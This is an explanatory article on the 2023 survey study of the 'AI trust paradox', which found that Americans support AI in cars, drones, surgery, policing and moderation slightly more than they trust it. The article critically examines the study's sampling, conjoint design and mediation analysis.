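# The AI trust paradox: the 2023 survey study by Kreps, George, Lushenko and Rao

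## What the study asked and how it defined trust and support

The AI trust paradox is a pattern in public opinion in which people support the use of artificial intelligence (AI) somewhat more than they trust it. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) reported it in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, based on a survey of 1,008 Americans about AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation. Average support was higher than average trust for all five uses, but the gap was small, about 5% of the length of the answer scale.

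Sarah Kreps, Julie George, Paul Lushenko and Adi Rao worked at Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute and Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. They ran the survey from 7 to 21 October 2022 and published the article in the journal PLOS ONE on 18 July 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the respondents answered before chatbots made AI an everyday tool for many people. Most of them probably thought of AI as something that companies, hospitals and governments ran, rather than a program they could talk to.

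The study had two parts. In the first, respondents read short descriptions of imaginary AI systems and said how much they supported and how much they trusted each one. In the second, a separate experiment, the researchers tested five beliefs, such as a fear of missing out, that might explain why people support AI they do not trust.

### Who answered

Kreps and colleagues recruited respondents through Lucid, an online marketplace that connects researchers with survey-takers from many suppliers. Lucid filled quotas for age, gender, race and location so that the sample roughly matched the US population on those four traits. In a probability sample, researchers instead draw people at random from the whole population, so they can calculate how far chance alone might have skewed the results. A quota sample consists of volunteers, and the quotas control only how many people from each group take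 part, not which ones volunteer.

Kreps and colleagues describe their sample as representative and cite Coppock and McClellan (2019), *Validating the demographic, political, psychological, and experimental results*, for Lucid's reliability. Coppock and McClellan repeated five well-known survey experiments on 3,504 Lucid respondents and got results close to the originals in all but one, an experiment on correcting a false rumour about US health reform. But they do not generally recommend using Lucid, or any sample of volunteers, to describe what a whole population thinks. They also point out that quotas match each characteristic separately and not necessarily in combination, so a sample can contain the right share of women and the right share of pensioners but too few women pensioners.

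Comparisons within the 2023 study's sample are more reliable than estimates of national opinion based on it. If respondents supported a more accurate system more than a less accurate one, other Americans probably would too, but the sample's average level of support is a less reliable guide to the country's.

The gap between support and trust falls somewhere in between. The same people answered both questions, so if Lucid's volunteers are keener on technology than most Americans, that would raise both answers, and subtracting one from the other would remove much of the error. The error would remain if people who fill in online surveys are also unusually willing to put up with technology they have doubts about, which is at least possible. Coppock and McClellan give theories that depend on people's digital literacy as an example of where an online sample might mislead, and attitudes to AI could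 well depend on digital literacy too.

### Why the result seemed puzzling

Kreps, George, Lushenko and Rao called the pattern a paradox because in earlier research trust and acceptance had tended to rise and fall together. One study they cite, Xiao, Liu and Feldman's *How does trust affect acceptance of a nuclear power plant (NPP)* (2017), surveyed 491 people who lived or worked within 30 kilometres of the Qinshan nuclear plant in eastern China. It separated goodwill trust, the belief that the people in charge are sincere and reliable, from competence trust, the belief that they can manage the risks. Respondents with more goodwill trust saw less danger in the plant, and those with more competence trust saw more benefit in it. Seeing less danger and seeing more benefit were each associated with greater acceptance.

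Xiao and colleagues measured trust in the government departments, operators and experts responsible for a nuclear plant, rather than in its reactors. Questions about trust in AI have the same ambiguity, because someone who says they trust AI in police surveillance may be thinking of the software, the police, or both.

Choi and Ji (2015), in *Investigating the Importance of Trust on Adopting an Autonomous Vehicle*, surveyed 552 drivers and found that trust and perceived usefulness were the main influences on whether people intended to use a driverless car. Drivers with more trust also saw less risk. Kreps and colleagues cite similar work on mobile banking. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, first studied students' attitudes to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, then a representative US sample's attitudes to smart technologies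 in general. In both groups, people with more trust were more willing to use the technology, mainly because they found it more useful and felt more positive about it.

The gap is less surprising than the word "paradox" suggests, because these findings show only that people who trust a technology more also tend to accept it more, not that the average person's trust and acceptance are equal. Suppose three people rate their trust in a technology at 1, 2 and 3 out of 5, and their support for it at 2, 3 and 4. Trust and support rise together perfectly, yet all three people support the technology more than they trust it.

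In earlier studies, Choi and Ji found that usefulness matters alongside trust, and Xiao and colleagues found the same of perceived benefit. This is another possible reason for a gap between trust and support, since someone with moderate trust in a technology may still accept it if it does something they want.

### Social media and the privacy paradox

The researchers took social media as their example of an exception to the usual pattern, because people use it heavily while worrying about privacy, misinformation and how platforms moderate posts. They reasoned that people might take a similar attitude to AI more widely. The comparison is looser than it looks, because the evidence about social media concerns people's own use of it, while the new survey asked what they thought of AI systems that mostly other people would operate.

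Privacy researchers had been debating a similar puzzle for two decades. Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, traces it to an experiment in 2000 in which online shoppers, many of whom had said they cared about their privacy, disclosed a great deal about themselves to an animated sales bot. The puzzle got the name "privacy paradox" in 2007. In a later German experiment that Solove describes, people could buy a DVD from either of two online shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Although 95% of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all of them bought from the cheaper shop.

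Solove denies that such results show a paradox. He argues that a person's view of privacy is general, while a decision to give a shop a date of birth is a judgement about the risk of that one disclosure. The decision therefore reveals little about how much the person values privacy, and someone can make it while still worrying about privacy in general. Solove thus rejects both of the usual interpretations. One is that behaviour reveals what people really want, and that they do not value privacy very much. The other is that people do value privacy, but manipulation, habit or ignorance distorts their choices.

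*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) also denies the paradox, but for a different reason. Cofone tested whether people give up their data because they are tempted or because they cannot tell how large the risk is, and found that the seemingly inconsistent choices result from uncertainty about the risk. On this account, people choose sensibly with incomplete information.

Kreps and colleagues do not discuss this debate, and they cite a review of the privacy paradox only in passing, for a point about anticipated benefits. Solove's objection does not apply directly to their survey, because respondents rated their support for and trust in the same described system, so neither answer was more general than the other. But his underlying point, that two answers conflict only if they answer the same question, still applies, because whether AI should do a job is a different question from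 whether one trusts it to.

### Trust, support and use

People can reasonably support and use an AI system without trusting it much, or trust it without supporting or using it. If a town handed its late-night buses over to an AI driver, one resident might support the decision because otherwise no bus would run after midnight. She might not trust the AI enough to fall asleep on board or let her young son ride alone, but still take the bus home from work twice a week because taxis are expensive. Her neighbour might be sure that the AI drives better than any human, yet oppose the change because his brother used to drive the route, and never take the bus because he owns a car.

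Kreps and colleagues borrow their definition of trust from research on risk. Trusting a technology means being willing "to make oneself vulnerable" to it because one judges that its intentions or values resemble one's own. They define the trust paradox as the public's "willingness to support or use AI-enabled technologies that they do not trust". This definition combines support and use, which the bus example separates. The abstract mentions only people's willingness to use AI.

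After each description, respondents said whether they supported the use of AI in that setting and whether they trusted the use of AI for that purpose. The authors give three reasons for measuring trust rather than willingness to use AI: earlier studies of new technologies had measured trust, asking about trust tests public attitudes directly, and asking about use might increase the potential for "confirmation bias", the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They do not explain how that bias would arise, and the argument is not very convincing as it stands.

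A more practical reason to ask about support is that hardly any respondent will ever operate an armed drone or a police surveillance system. It makes more sense to ask whether such systems should be in use, because voters can influence that. However, the study therefore doesn't measure what people do, and someone can favour AI surgery for hospitals in general but refuse it for their own operation.

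Later writers have gone beyond the abstract's wording. *Beyond the machine*, a 2026 study of trust in AI in Japan and the United Kingdom by Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, cites the 2023 paper for the claim that people may be willing to "adopt or use" AI despite limited trust. The 2023 survey is not evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true.

In other research, people's trust in AI does not always match their use of it. In the psychology review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish the belief that a system deserves trust, the attitude of trusting it, and behaviour such as following its advice. They cite studies in which people reported trusting an AI system but then did not use it. In one cross-cultural study they cite, people reported less trust in AI than in a human as a moral adviser, but changed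 their judgements about as much after advice from either.

Everett and colleagues add that the word "trust" is ambiguous. Someone who says they trust an AI tool may mean that it performs well, that they would rely on it when unsure, that it is in some sense sincere or good, or simply that they use it. A survey with a single question about trust combines all these meanings in one number, and probably few respondents had in mind the study's definition, which refers to shared values.

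### The answer scale

Respondents gave both answers on a five-point scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The midpoint is 3, where a person leans neither way. For their main comparison the authors rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. The usual way to do this is to subtract 1 from the answer and divide by 4:

rescaled answer = (answer − 1) / 4

The five possible answers become 0, 0.25, 0.5 (neutral), 0.75 and 1, so a gap of 0.05 is a fifth of one step on the original scale. Average support would exceed average trust by that much if, for example, one respondent in five chose an answer one step higher for support than for trust and the other four gave the same answer to both questions.

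Scores on this scale measure how strongly respondents supported or trusted AI, not what percentage of them did. An average support of 0.57 does not mean that 57% of respondents were in favour, and a gap of 5% of the scale does not mean that 5% of them supported AI without trusting it. An average near 0.5 could come from a mostly neutral sample or from one split evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents.

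In the study's baseline scenario (a car under human control, with an algorithm that is right 85% of the time and rules set by its users), average support was 3.265 and average trust 3.096, or about 0.57 and 0.52 after rescaling. Both are slightly above the neutral midpoint, so the average respondent did not distrust this system, although some individuals did. Dolan (2023), in *The “trust paradox” of AI*, a news report on the study, nevertheless wrote that people supported AI technologies "despite distrusting them".

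The paper describes the paradox in two ways that are not equivalent. According to the abstract, willingness to use AI "exceeds" trust in it, which is true whenever average willingness is higher than average trust. According to the introduction, people support or use technologies that they "do not trust", which requires trust to be low. A respondent who answered 5 for support and 4 for trust would fit the first description but not the second.

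## The first experiment: how far support exceeds trust

The first experiment directly measured whether people support AI more than they trust it. Whether people distrust AI depends on the average level of trust, which the authors plot in a chart. They state the gap between average support and average trust in the text, but not the two averages, which readers can calculate from a table of regression results.

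### How the experiment worked

Kreps, George, Lushenko and Rao used a conjoint experiment, a type of survey in which people rate descriptions whose features vary at random. Each description combined four features:

- **Domain:** cars, armed drones, general surgery, social media content moderation or police surveillance.
- **Autonomy:** full machine control, control that could switch between human and machine, or full human control.
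- **Precision:** right 99%, 90% or 85% of the time.
- **Regulator:** government agencies, private industry, or individual and community users.

One respondent might have read about a police surveillance system that could switch between human and machine control, was right 90% of the time and was regulated by the government, and then about a fully autonomous car that was right 99% of the time and was regulated by private industry.

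The features can combine in 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 ways. Kreps and colleagues write in the text that each of the 1,008 respondents saw four descriptions, which would make 4,032 ratings of support and as many of trust. But they also mention more than 5,000 observations, and their table lists 5,040, or five per respondent, so "four" is probably a mistake.

Each combination got only about 37 of the 5,040 ratings, too few to compare individual combinations reliably. But each domain got about 1,000 ratings, and each level of the other features got about 1,700. Because the features varied at random, the police systems were on average about as accurate and as autonomous as the cars. If people rated the police systems higher, the difference must be due to the domain or to chance.

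A marginal mean is the average rating of all descriptions that share a feature. The difference between two marginal means, such as those for police surveillance and cars, is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), as Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. The trust paradox instead concerns the difference between the marginal means for support and trust for the same feature.

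### The size of the gap

On the 0-to-1 scale, average support exceeded average trust by 0.059 for police surveillance, 0.054 for drones, 0.050 for cars, 0.047 for surgery and 0.045 for content moderation. All five gaps were statistically significant at p < 0.001, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in fewer than one in a thousand surveys.

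The gap was about the same size whoever was in control: 0.052 under full human control, 0.051 under switchable control and 0.049 under full autonomy. It was 0.046 when users were the regulators, 0.050 for private industry and 0.057 for government agencies. For precision, the authors give a figure only for the middle level, 0.055. The regression table implies about 0.046 for systems that were right 85% of the time and 0.051 for those that were right 99% of the time. (The text calls the top level 95% at this point, but the description of the design and the regression table both have 99%.)

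Kreps and colleagues single out police surveillance in their abstract. It had the largest gap between support and trust, but that gap was only 0.014 larger than the smallest, which was for content moderation. The difference is about a twentieth of one step on the five-point answer scale, and the article's main text includes no test of whether the gaps differ from one another. Another sample could easily put the five domains in a different order. The differences are too small to support much of a theory, but the gap was nearly as large for systems with a government regulator as for police surveillance, so perhaps people are more willing to give the state new tools than to trust it with them.

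### What changed people's answers

The AMCEs below are in steps on the original five-point scale, before the authors added personal characteristics such as age to the analysis.

| Change in the description | Effect on support | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time instead of 85% | +0.386 | +0.366 |
| Right 90% of the time instead of 85% | +0.122 | +0.086 |
| Full autonomy instead of human control | −0.128 | −0.114 |
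| Switchable control instead of human control | +0.021 | +0.027 |
| Police surveillance instead of cars | +0.150 | +0.113 |
| Private industry instead of users as regulator | +0.016 | +0.002 |
| Government agencies instead of users as regulator | +0.038 | −0.004 |

The standard errors are about 0.04 (0.05 for the domains), so effects smaller than roughly 0.08 (0.11 for the domains) could easily be due to chance. Accuracy had the largest effect. Full autonomy lowered both support and trust, and police surveillance scored higher than cars on both measures. The regulator made no detectable difference, and neither did replacing cars with drones, surgery or content moderation.

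Kreps et al. write in their discussion that people were more willing to use AI under switchable control than under either full autonomy or full human control, and Dolan repeated this in his news report. The table supports only the comparison with full autonomy. The difference between switchable and human control is well within the range of chance, and Kreps et al. report no effect there in their results section.

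Kreps et al. also contrast support with trust at the 90% level, where the effect on support is significant and the effect on trust is not. This contrast appears only when they control for personal characteristics. The effects are then 0.108 on support and 0.074 on trust, and the difference between them is smaller than either standard error. These results therefore don't show that a moderate gain in accuracy increases people's support but not their trust.

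The four features together explained only 2.4% of the variation in support and 2.1% in trust. Most of the variation must have come from differences between respondents and from chance. Adding sex, age, education, income, race and conservatism raised the figures to 7.1% and 6.2%. Men's ratings were higher than women's by 0.19 for support and 0.21 for trust. Both ratings were 0.008 lower for each additional year of age, so a 70-year-old's ratings would be about 0.32 lower than an otherwise similar 30-year-old's. That is nearly as large as the difference between 85% and 99% accuracy. More educated people gave slightly higher ratings on both questions. These are associations and don't show that age, sex or education caused the differences.

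White respondents' ratings did not differ significantly from other respondents'. This surprised the researchers, given earlier evidence that policing algorithms are biased and that Black Americans are more distrustful of facial recognition. In a supplementary analysis, they found no strong differences between domains in how much ethnicity mattered.

### How much people trusted AI

The regression table makes it possible to put numbers on the averages in the authors' chart, if each level of each feature came up equally often. What follows is a calculation from that table, not a set of numbers from the article's text. It starts from the baseline scenario, the human-controlled car, and adds the average effect of domain, autonomy, precision and regulator, in that order:

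average support = 3.265 + 0.053 − 0.036 + 0.169 + 0.018 ≈ 3.47

average trust = 3.096 + 0.050 − 0.029 + 0.151 − 0.001 ≈ 3.27

The 0.053, for example, is the average of the five domain effects on support, counting cars as zero. Both results are above the neutral midpoint of 3. The same method gives an average for each domain:

| Domain | Support (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Police surveillance | 3.57 | 3.33 |
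| General surgery | 3.48 | 3.30 |
| Armed drones | 3.47 | 3.25 |
| Cars | 3.42 | 3.22 |
| Content moderation | 3.41 | 3.24 |

Before rounding, the differences between these averages match the published gaps to three decimal places in all five domains, so the assumption of equal frequency is probably close to the truth.

Police surveillance, the authors' leading example of the paradox, was both the most trusted and the most supported of the five uses. Its support was high enough that it also had the largest gap between support and trust.

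Even the least trusted of the 135 combinations has an estimated trust close to neutral, at 3.096 − 0.114 − 0.004 ≈ 2.98. It is a fully autonomous car that is right 85% of the time and has a government regulator. Only three other combinations fall below 3, all of them fully autonomous systems with 85% accuracy. (These estimates assume that the effects of the features add up, as the study's regression does.) A driverless car that was wrong 15% of the time would be extremely dangerous, so it is odd that people were roughly neutral about trusting it. Perhaps few of them pictured the car on a road, and many were rating AI in general. The features explain only a small share of the variation in trust, which is consistent with this explanation.

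On average, people trusted AI slightly less than they supported it, but they did not distrust it. The results fit the abstract's definition of the paradox, that willingness exceeds trust, much better than the introduction's, that people support technologies they do not trust.

### A misleading illustration

Summing up their first experiment before turning to the second, Kreps and colleagues write that people support these technologies at "substantially higher rates" than they trust them. Their example is police surveillance, with 0.155 for support and 0.117 for trust. But these figures are average marginal component effects (AMCEs) from the analysis that controls for personal characteristics. They measure how much more people supported and trusted police surveillance than cars, not the levels of support and trust.

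Political scientists often make this kind of mistake. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, point out that an AMCE measures a change from a baseline, yet most published conjoint studies also use AMCEs to describe how favourable people are. They show that when researchers compare groups of respondents this way, the size and even the direction of the differences can depend on which baseline the researchers happened to choose. They recommend marginal means instead, and Kreps and colleagues cite their paper when calculating marginal means.

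The results for the other domains show why the illustration fails. Compared with cars, surgery raised support by 0.067 and trust by 0.079, while content moderation lowered support by 0.002 and raised trust by 0.019. If these numbers were levels, people would trust AI surgery and AI moderation more than they support them, which is the opposite of what the marginal means show. The error affects only the example, because the paper's main evidence for the paradox is the gap between marginal means.

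That evidence is fairly strong. The same people answered both questions, every gap reported with a figure is significant at p < 0.001, and support is higher than trust at all 14 levels of the four features. Careless answers are unlikely to have produced the gap. Random errors in ratings mostly cancel out in the average, so they make a gap harder to detect without creating one. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight conjoint studies and found that people who faced the same choice twice within moments picked the same option only about 75% of the time, but those studies asked people to choose between two options, not to give ratings.

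### Is the gap about AI?

A gap this uniform is good evidence that support was higher than trust, but it is also harder to interpret. The gap was marginally smaller under full autonomy (0.049) than under full human control (0.052), which the authors describe as having "no machine assistance or involvement". If unease about machines making decisions caused the gap, it should grow as the machine takes over.

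This result counts against the idea that people hold back trust because a human has given up control. But the gap may still have something to do with AI, because the researchers had told respondents that all the scenarios were applications of AI, and both questions asked about the use of AI. Someone reading about a human-controlled system that was "correct 99% of the time" could reasonably assume that an algorithm was still giving advice.

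"Trust" may also be a more demanding word than "support". People might more readily agree that a city should have a bus service than that they trust it. If so, a similar gap would appear for every kind of AI, as it did here, and for many things other than AI. The order of the questions could also contribute, because someone who has just approved of a system may use the next question to register a doubt. The article's main text lists support first and does not say whether the order varied in this experiment.

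The study cannot settle this because all its descriptions were of AI. A comparison would need matching descriptions without AI, such as police officers watching camera footage themselves, with the same two questions after each.

Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) made part of that comparison in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*. In March and April 2024, 1,491 members of a probability-based US panel each read three short texts, on language, medicine and dating. Some read only about AI advances, including an algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images and chatbots that act as romantic partners. The others read about scientific advances in the same fields that did not involve AI. People trusted the AI advances less. The difference was smallest in medicine and largest in dating. It was also greater among women and older people, groups that also gave AI lower ratings in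 the 2023 study.

So describing something as AI probably lowers trust, although the two sets of texts were about different inventions, which may explain some of the difference. Nikolova and Angrisani measured trust but not support. If describing something as AI lowers support as much as it lowers trust, the gap between the two would be just as large for inventions not described as AI, and the trust paradox would be a general fact about how people answer the two questions.

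### How many people support AI they distrust?

Many respondents could have been distrustful even though average trust was slightly above neutral. Individual ratings typically differed from the regression's predictions by more than one point on the scale. If trust ratings followed a bell curve with that spread, about a quarter would be 1 or 2, on the "disagree" side. Some of those respondents may well have supported the system they distrusted, which would fit the introduction's definition of the paradox exactly.

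The average gap, about 0.2 of a step on the five-point scale, cannot show how many people supported AI they distrusted. One rating in ten could produce it by combining support of 4 with trust of 2, if support and trust were equal in the other nine. One in five could also produce it by combining support of 4 with trust of 3, again with the rest equal, but then nobody would be supporting AI they distrusted. Some people may also have trusted a system more than they supported it, which would have lowered the average and masked some of the ratings where support exceeded trust.

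The article's main text does not report how many respondents agreed with the support question but disagreed with the trust question for the same system. Kreps and colleagues have put their anonymised data in a public archive, the Harvard Dataverse, so other researchers could count these respondents.

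## The second experiment: does it explain the gap?

To test five possible reasons for the gap, Kreps and colleagues gave the same respondents a second experiment after the first.

### The five explanations

One possible explanation is the fear of missing out. It can lead people to buy a product or seek an experience they expect to regret, and researchers have blamed it for smartphone overuse, lack of sleep and drug abuse. People may worry that others will use AI if they don't. This explanation makes most sense for things people choose for themselves, like a phone app. It makes less sense for armed drones, since ordinary citizens don't miss out by not having one, although a military officer might worry about falling behind a rival army.

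The simplest of the five explanations for a gap is that people may think the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. A patient might have doubts about a surgical robot but still want hospitals to use it because the alternative is a long wait.

The efficiency explanation is less clear. Kreps and colleagues reason that people may see few economically viable alternatives to AI, because machines already diagnose illnesses, replace workers on assembly lines and carry loads too heavy for humans. But they tested the belief that AI is an effective substitute for humans doing the same task. Someone who believes that AI does a job well has some reason to trust it, so this belief could easily raise trust as much as support.

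Optimists about technology may accept a flawed system today because they expect better versions later. Respondents rated a statement that the right safeguards might not exist yet but would in the future.

The last possible reason for the gap is transparency. People often distrust AI because they cannot see how it reaches its decisions, and they might support it anyway if someone explained how it worked. But the explanation would presumably raise their trust too, which is a reason to expect a smaller gap. Kreps and colleagues themselves quote Elon Musk's remark that "transparency is key to trust".

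### How the experiment worked

The researchers randomly assigned respondents to seven groups, which would have had about 144 people each if the split was even. The control group read one sentence saying that advances in AI had led to new technologies. Each of the other six groups read about one use of AI (armed drones, driverless cars or social media content moderation) and one purpose (to enhance human judgment or to replace it).

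Kreps and colleagues chose these three uses because scholars regard them as the most hotly debated. They left out police surveillance, so the second experiment could not show why that use had the largest gap.

Respondents then used the same five-point scale as before to rate their support for the technology, their trust in it, their understanding of AI, and their agreement with a statement for each of the five beliefs.

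### What changed support and trust

Support and trust were lower in all six groups than in the control group. They fell most for content moderation that replaces human judgment, by 18.73% for trust and 18.48% for support. People preferred moderation that enhances human judgment, by 8.87% for support and 7.53% for trust.

In the researchers' regression with personal characteristics included, moderation that replaces human judgment lowered support by 0.66 of a step on the five-point scale and trust by 0.64. So trust fell slightly more in percentage terms, but support fell slightly more in steps. This makes sense if the percentages are relative to the control group's averages and trust started lower. Dividing each fall in steps by the matching percentage gives rough averages for the control group:

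support: 0.66 / 0.1848 ≈ 3.57

trust: 0.64 / 0.1873 ≈ 3.42

On this estimate, the control group had a gap of about 0.15 of a step, close to the 0.2 in the first experiment. If so, the gap appears even when people have read only one bland sentence about AI.

For drones, trust held up better than support. That would narrow the gap, although drones had the second-largest gap in the first experiment. People also rated drones higher when AI replaced human judgment than when it enhanced it, the opposite of the result for moderation. Kreps and colleagues suggest that people may know little about how drones work, think drones already use more AI than they do, or be more open to autonomous drones than most scholars believe.

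Because the researchers assigned the groups at random, these differences are good evidence that people like AI in general more than these three uses of it. That isn't very surprising, since the researchers picked the uses for being controversial. People's preference for moderation that assists human judgment over moderation that replaces it is more informative, but the drone result shows that this preference doesn't hold for every use.

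The low ratings for moderation are harder to reconcile with the first experiment, where people supported AI moderation about as much as AI cars. The earlier descriptions always gave an accuracy of at least 85% and named a regulator. Without those details, people may have thought of their own experiences with social media, though this is only a guess.

People who read about cars that enhance human judgment also rated their understanding of AI 10.14% higher than the control group did. Reading about either kind of content moderation made no significant difference. The car groups supported AI less than the control group did, so people who said they understood AI better did not necessarily support it more.

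### How mediation analysis works

Kreps and colleagues then tried to find out why support and trust had fallen, focusing on moderation that replaces human judgment. They used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment (here, reading about this kind of moderation) into a part that works through a particular belief, called the mediator, and a part that does not.

The calculation has three steps:

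1. Estimate how much the treatment changes the belief. Call this *a*.
2. Estimate how much the attitude changes with each extra step of agreement with the belief, comparing people who had the same treatment. Call this *b*.
3. Multiply *a* by *b* to get the indirect effect, which works through the belief, and divide by the total effect of the treatment to get the share explained.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out the equations behind this method. In simplified notation, they are:

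belief = constant + *a* × treatment + error

attitude = constant + *c* × treatment + *b* × belief + error

total effect = *c* + *a* × *b*

Here *c* is the direct effect, the part that does not work through the belief.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that agreement that the benefits outweigh the risks falls by 0.3 of a step when people read about AI moderation (*a* = −0.3), and that support is 0.4 of a step higher for each extra step of agreement (*b* = 0.4). The indirect effect is −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12. If the treatment lowers support by 0.6 of a step in total, the belief explains 0.12 / 0.6 = 20% of the fall.

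Four of the five beliefs had a significant effect in the actual study:

| Belief | Share explained | p-value in the Sobel test, for support |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 15.9% | 0.003 |
| Fear of missing out | 13.9% | 0.01 |
| Optimism about future safeguards | 13.7% | 0.007 |
| AI as an efficient substitute | 12% | 0.02 |

Transparency had no significant effect. The percentages are probably shares of the total effect, because that is what the calculation Kreps and colleagues describe would give. But they describe the percentages as how much "less likely" people were to hold each belief, which would be a measure of *a*.

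The Sobel test checks whether chance alone could have produced the indirect effect. It divides *a* × *b* by an estimate of its standard error:

z = *ab* / √(*b*² × variance of *a* + *a*² × variance of *b*)

In the invented example, standard errors of 0.1 for *a* and 0.05 for *b* would give a z of about −2.8 and a p-value of about 0.005. The test assumes that *a* and *b* measure causal effects. If something other than a causal effect makes *b* too high, the p-value can still be very low.

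### Why this does not explain the gap

The mediation analysis concerns why people rated AI moderation lower than AI in general, whereas the trust paradox is that people rate the same system higher on support than on trust. Explaining the first gap need not explain the second, and the figures suggest that it doesn't here.

A belief that changes support and trust equally leaves the gap between them as it was. The effect of the treatment on the gap through a belief is:

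*a* × *b* for support − *a* × *b* for trust = *a* × (*b* for support − *b* for trust)

When the two values of *b* are similar, the result is close to zero, no matter how strongly the belief affects each attitude. Kreps and colleagues report nearly identical Sobel results for support and trust.

The belief that benefits outweigh risks explained the largest share of the fall in support, 15.9%, or about 0.105 of a step out of 0.66. If it explained the same share of the 0.64 fall in trust, that would be about 0.102, so the belief would have changed the gap by 0.003 of a step. The whole gap in the first experiment was about 0.2. Even if the belief explained only 12% of the fall in trust, it would have changed the gap by less than 0.03.

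The treatment also narrowed the gap by only 0.02, since support fell by 0.66 and trust by 0.64. This comparison is stronger evidence than the mediation analysis because it depends only on random assignment. One belief could have narrowed the gap while something else widened it by the same amount, but nothing in the results suggests that.

The direction of the results doesn't fit the explanation well either. People who read about AI moderation agreed less with the four beliefs and supported the technology less. The analysis may therefore help explain why people turned against a use of AI, but the researchers had proposed the beliefs to explain why people support AI despite their doubts. They also ran the analysis on content moderation, which had the smallest gap of the five uses in the first experiment.

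Kreps and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, writing that the two experiments are not directly comparable and that in the second "we do not directly study the 'trust paradox' identified above". Yet in the abstract they claim that the second experiment helps explain "why individuals use AI-enabled technologies that they do not trust". They also claim there, more cautiously, that the beliefs "help account for public attitudes of support". That may be true, but the beliefs seem to account for trust about equally well.

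Dolan wrote in his news report that these beliefs could lead people to support AI even if they had relatively little trust in it. That is a fair summary of the researchers' hypothesis, which the experiment did not test.

A more direct analysis would subtract each respondent's trust from their support and check whether the difference is larger among people who hold a given belief. The study's public data should make this possible, but a correlation would not show whether the belief caused the difference.

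### The researchers did not assign the beliefs at random

Even the narrower claim that the beliefs explain why support fell has a more general problem. Kreps and colleagues randomly assigned who read about AI moderation, but not who believed that its benefits outweighed its risks. People who like new technology will tend to agree with that statement and to support AI moderation, even if neither opinion causes the other. The estimate of *b* would then be too high, and so would the share explained. In the invented example, if the true value of *b* were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the belief would explain 5% of the fall instead of 20%.

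*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example in which weekly quizzes improve students' scores on a calculus exam. Researchers might want to know whether the quizzes worked by making students study more. But students who love mathematics also study more, and they do other things that raise their grades. Mediation analysis attributes all of this to study hours, so it exaggerates how much of the quizzes' effect those hours explain. In a simulation by Simonsohn, the analysis attributed an entire effect to a mediator that explained none of it.

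Attitudes can also influence beliefs, since a respondent may deny that AI moderation has benefits simply because he dislikes it. Chaudoin, Gaines and Livny (2021), in *Survey Design, Order Effects, and Causal Mediation Analysis*, found that asking about beliefs before or after attitudes can change the results of a mediation analysis, even when the treatment effect is similar. They usually recommend randomising the order, as Kreps and colleagues did. Randomising prevents one order from affecting everybody's answers, but it cannot show whether the belief caused the attitude or the reverse.

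Imai, Keele and Yamamoto's approach to mediation analysis requires an assumption called sequential ignorability. The treatment must be as good as random, and among people with the same treatment and recorded background, the belief must be as good as random too. An experiment guarantees the first condition but not the second.

The five beliefs probably also influence one another. For example, someone might think that AI moderation has large benefits because it does the work of thousands of people. Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011), in *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, show that the assumption fails when the treatment changes one belief and that belief then affects both another belief and the attitude. The four shares may also overlap, so adding them up would not show that the beliefs explain 55.5% of the fall.

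Kreps and colleagues call such criticisms "valid concerns" and quote Simonsohn and Miles. In *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022), Miles warns that even a well-controlled randomised experiment cannot eliminate confounders that the treatment itself produces. For example, reading about AI moderation might make people think of censorship, which could lower both their view of its benefits and their support for it.

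The researchers reply that earlier studies of attitudes to AI also relied on sequential ignorability. They add that they took the beliefs they studied from existing research because looking for them in respondents' open-ended answers could have introduced bias. The first point shows only that the assumption is common. The second is a sensible precaution, but it does not rule out that some people's general liking for technology affects all their answers.

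Imai, Keele and Yamamoto recommend a sensitivity analysis, which shows how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn a result. Kreps and colleagues report the Sobel test as their robustness check, but it does not assess sensitivity to unmeasured influences.

Many political scientists test explanations less formally. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) reviewed 487 empirical articles in three leading journals. Of the 161 that tested a causal explanation quantitatively, only 16 used formal mediation analysis. About 40% checked whether the treatment had changed the proposed mediator. The paper shows that this check can neither establish nor rule out an explanation without further assumptions.

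### How to test the explanations

Researchers could instead change what people believe, or at least what they know. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving some respondents information about the mediator and withholding it from others. To test the fear of missing out, researchers could tell some people that most cities already use an AI system and others that few do, then ask both groups about support and trust. If the fear contributes to the gap between support and trust, that gap should be wider in the first group.

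Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, go further by combining two experiments. One randomly varies both the feature of interest and the mediator. In the other, separate respondents see all the features except the mediator, which they guess. In a test with imaginary candidates for mayor, respondents' assumptions about a candidate's party explained much of the effect of race but little of the effect of political experience. The method still needs assumptions that no experiment can guarantee, but it doesn't require asking the same people about both their beliefs and attitudes.

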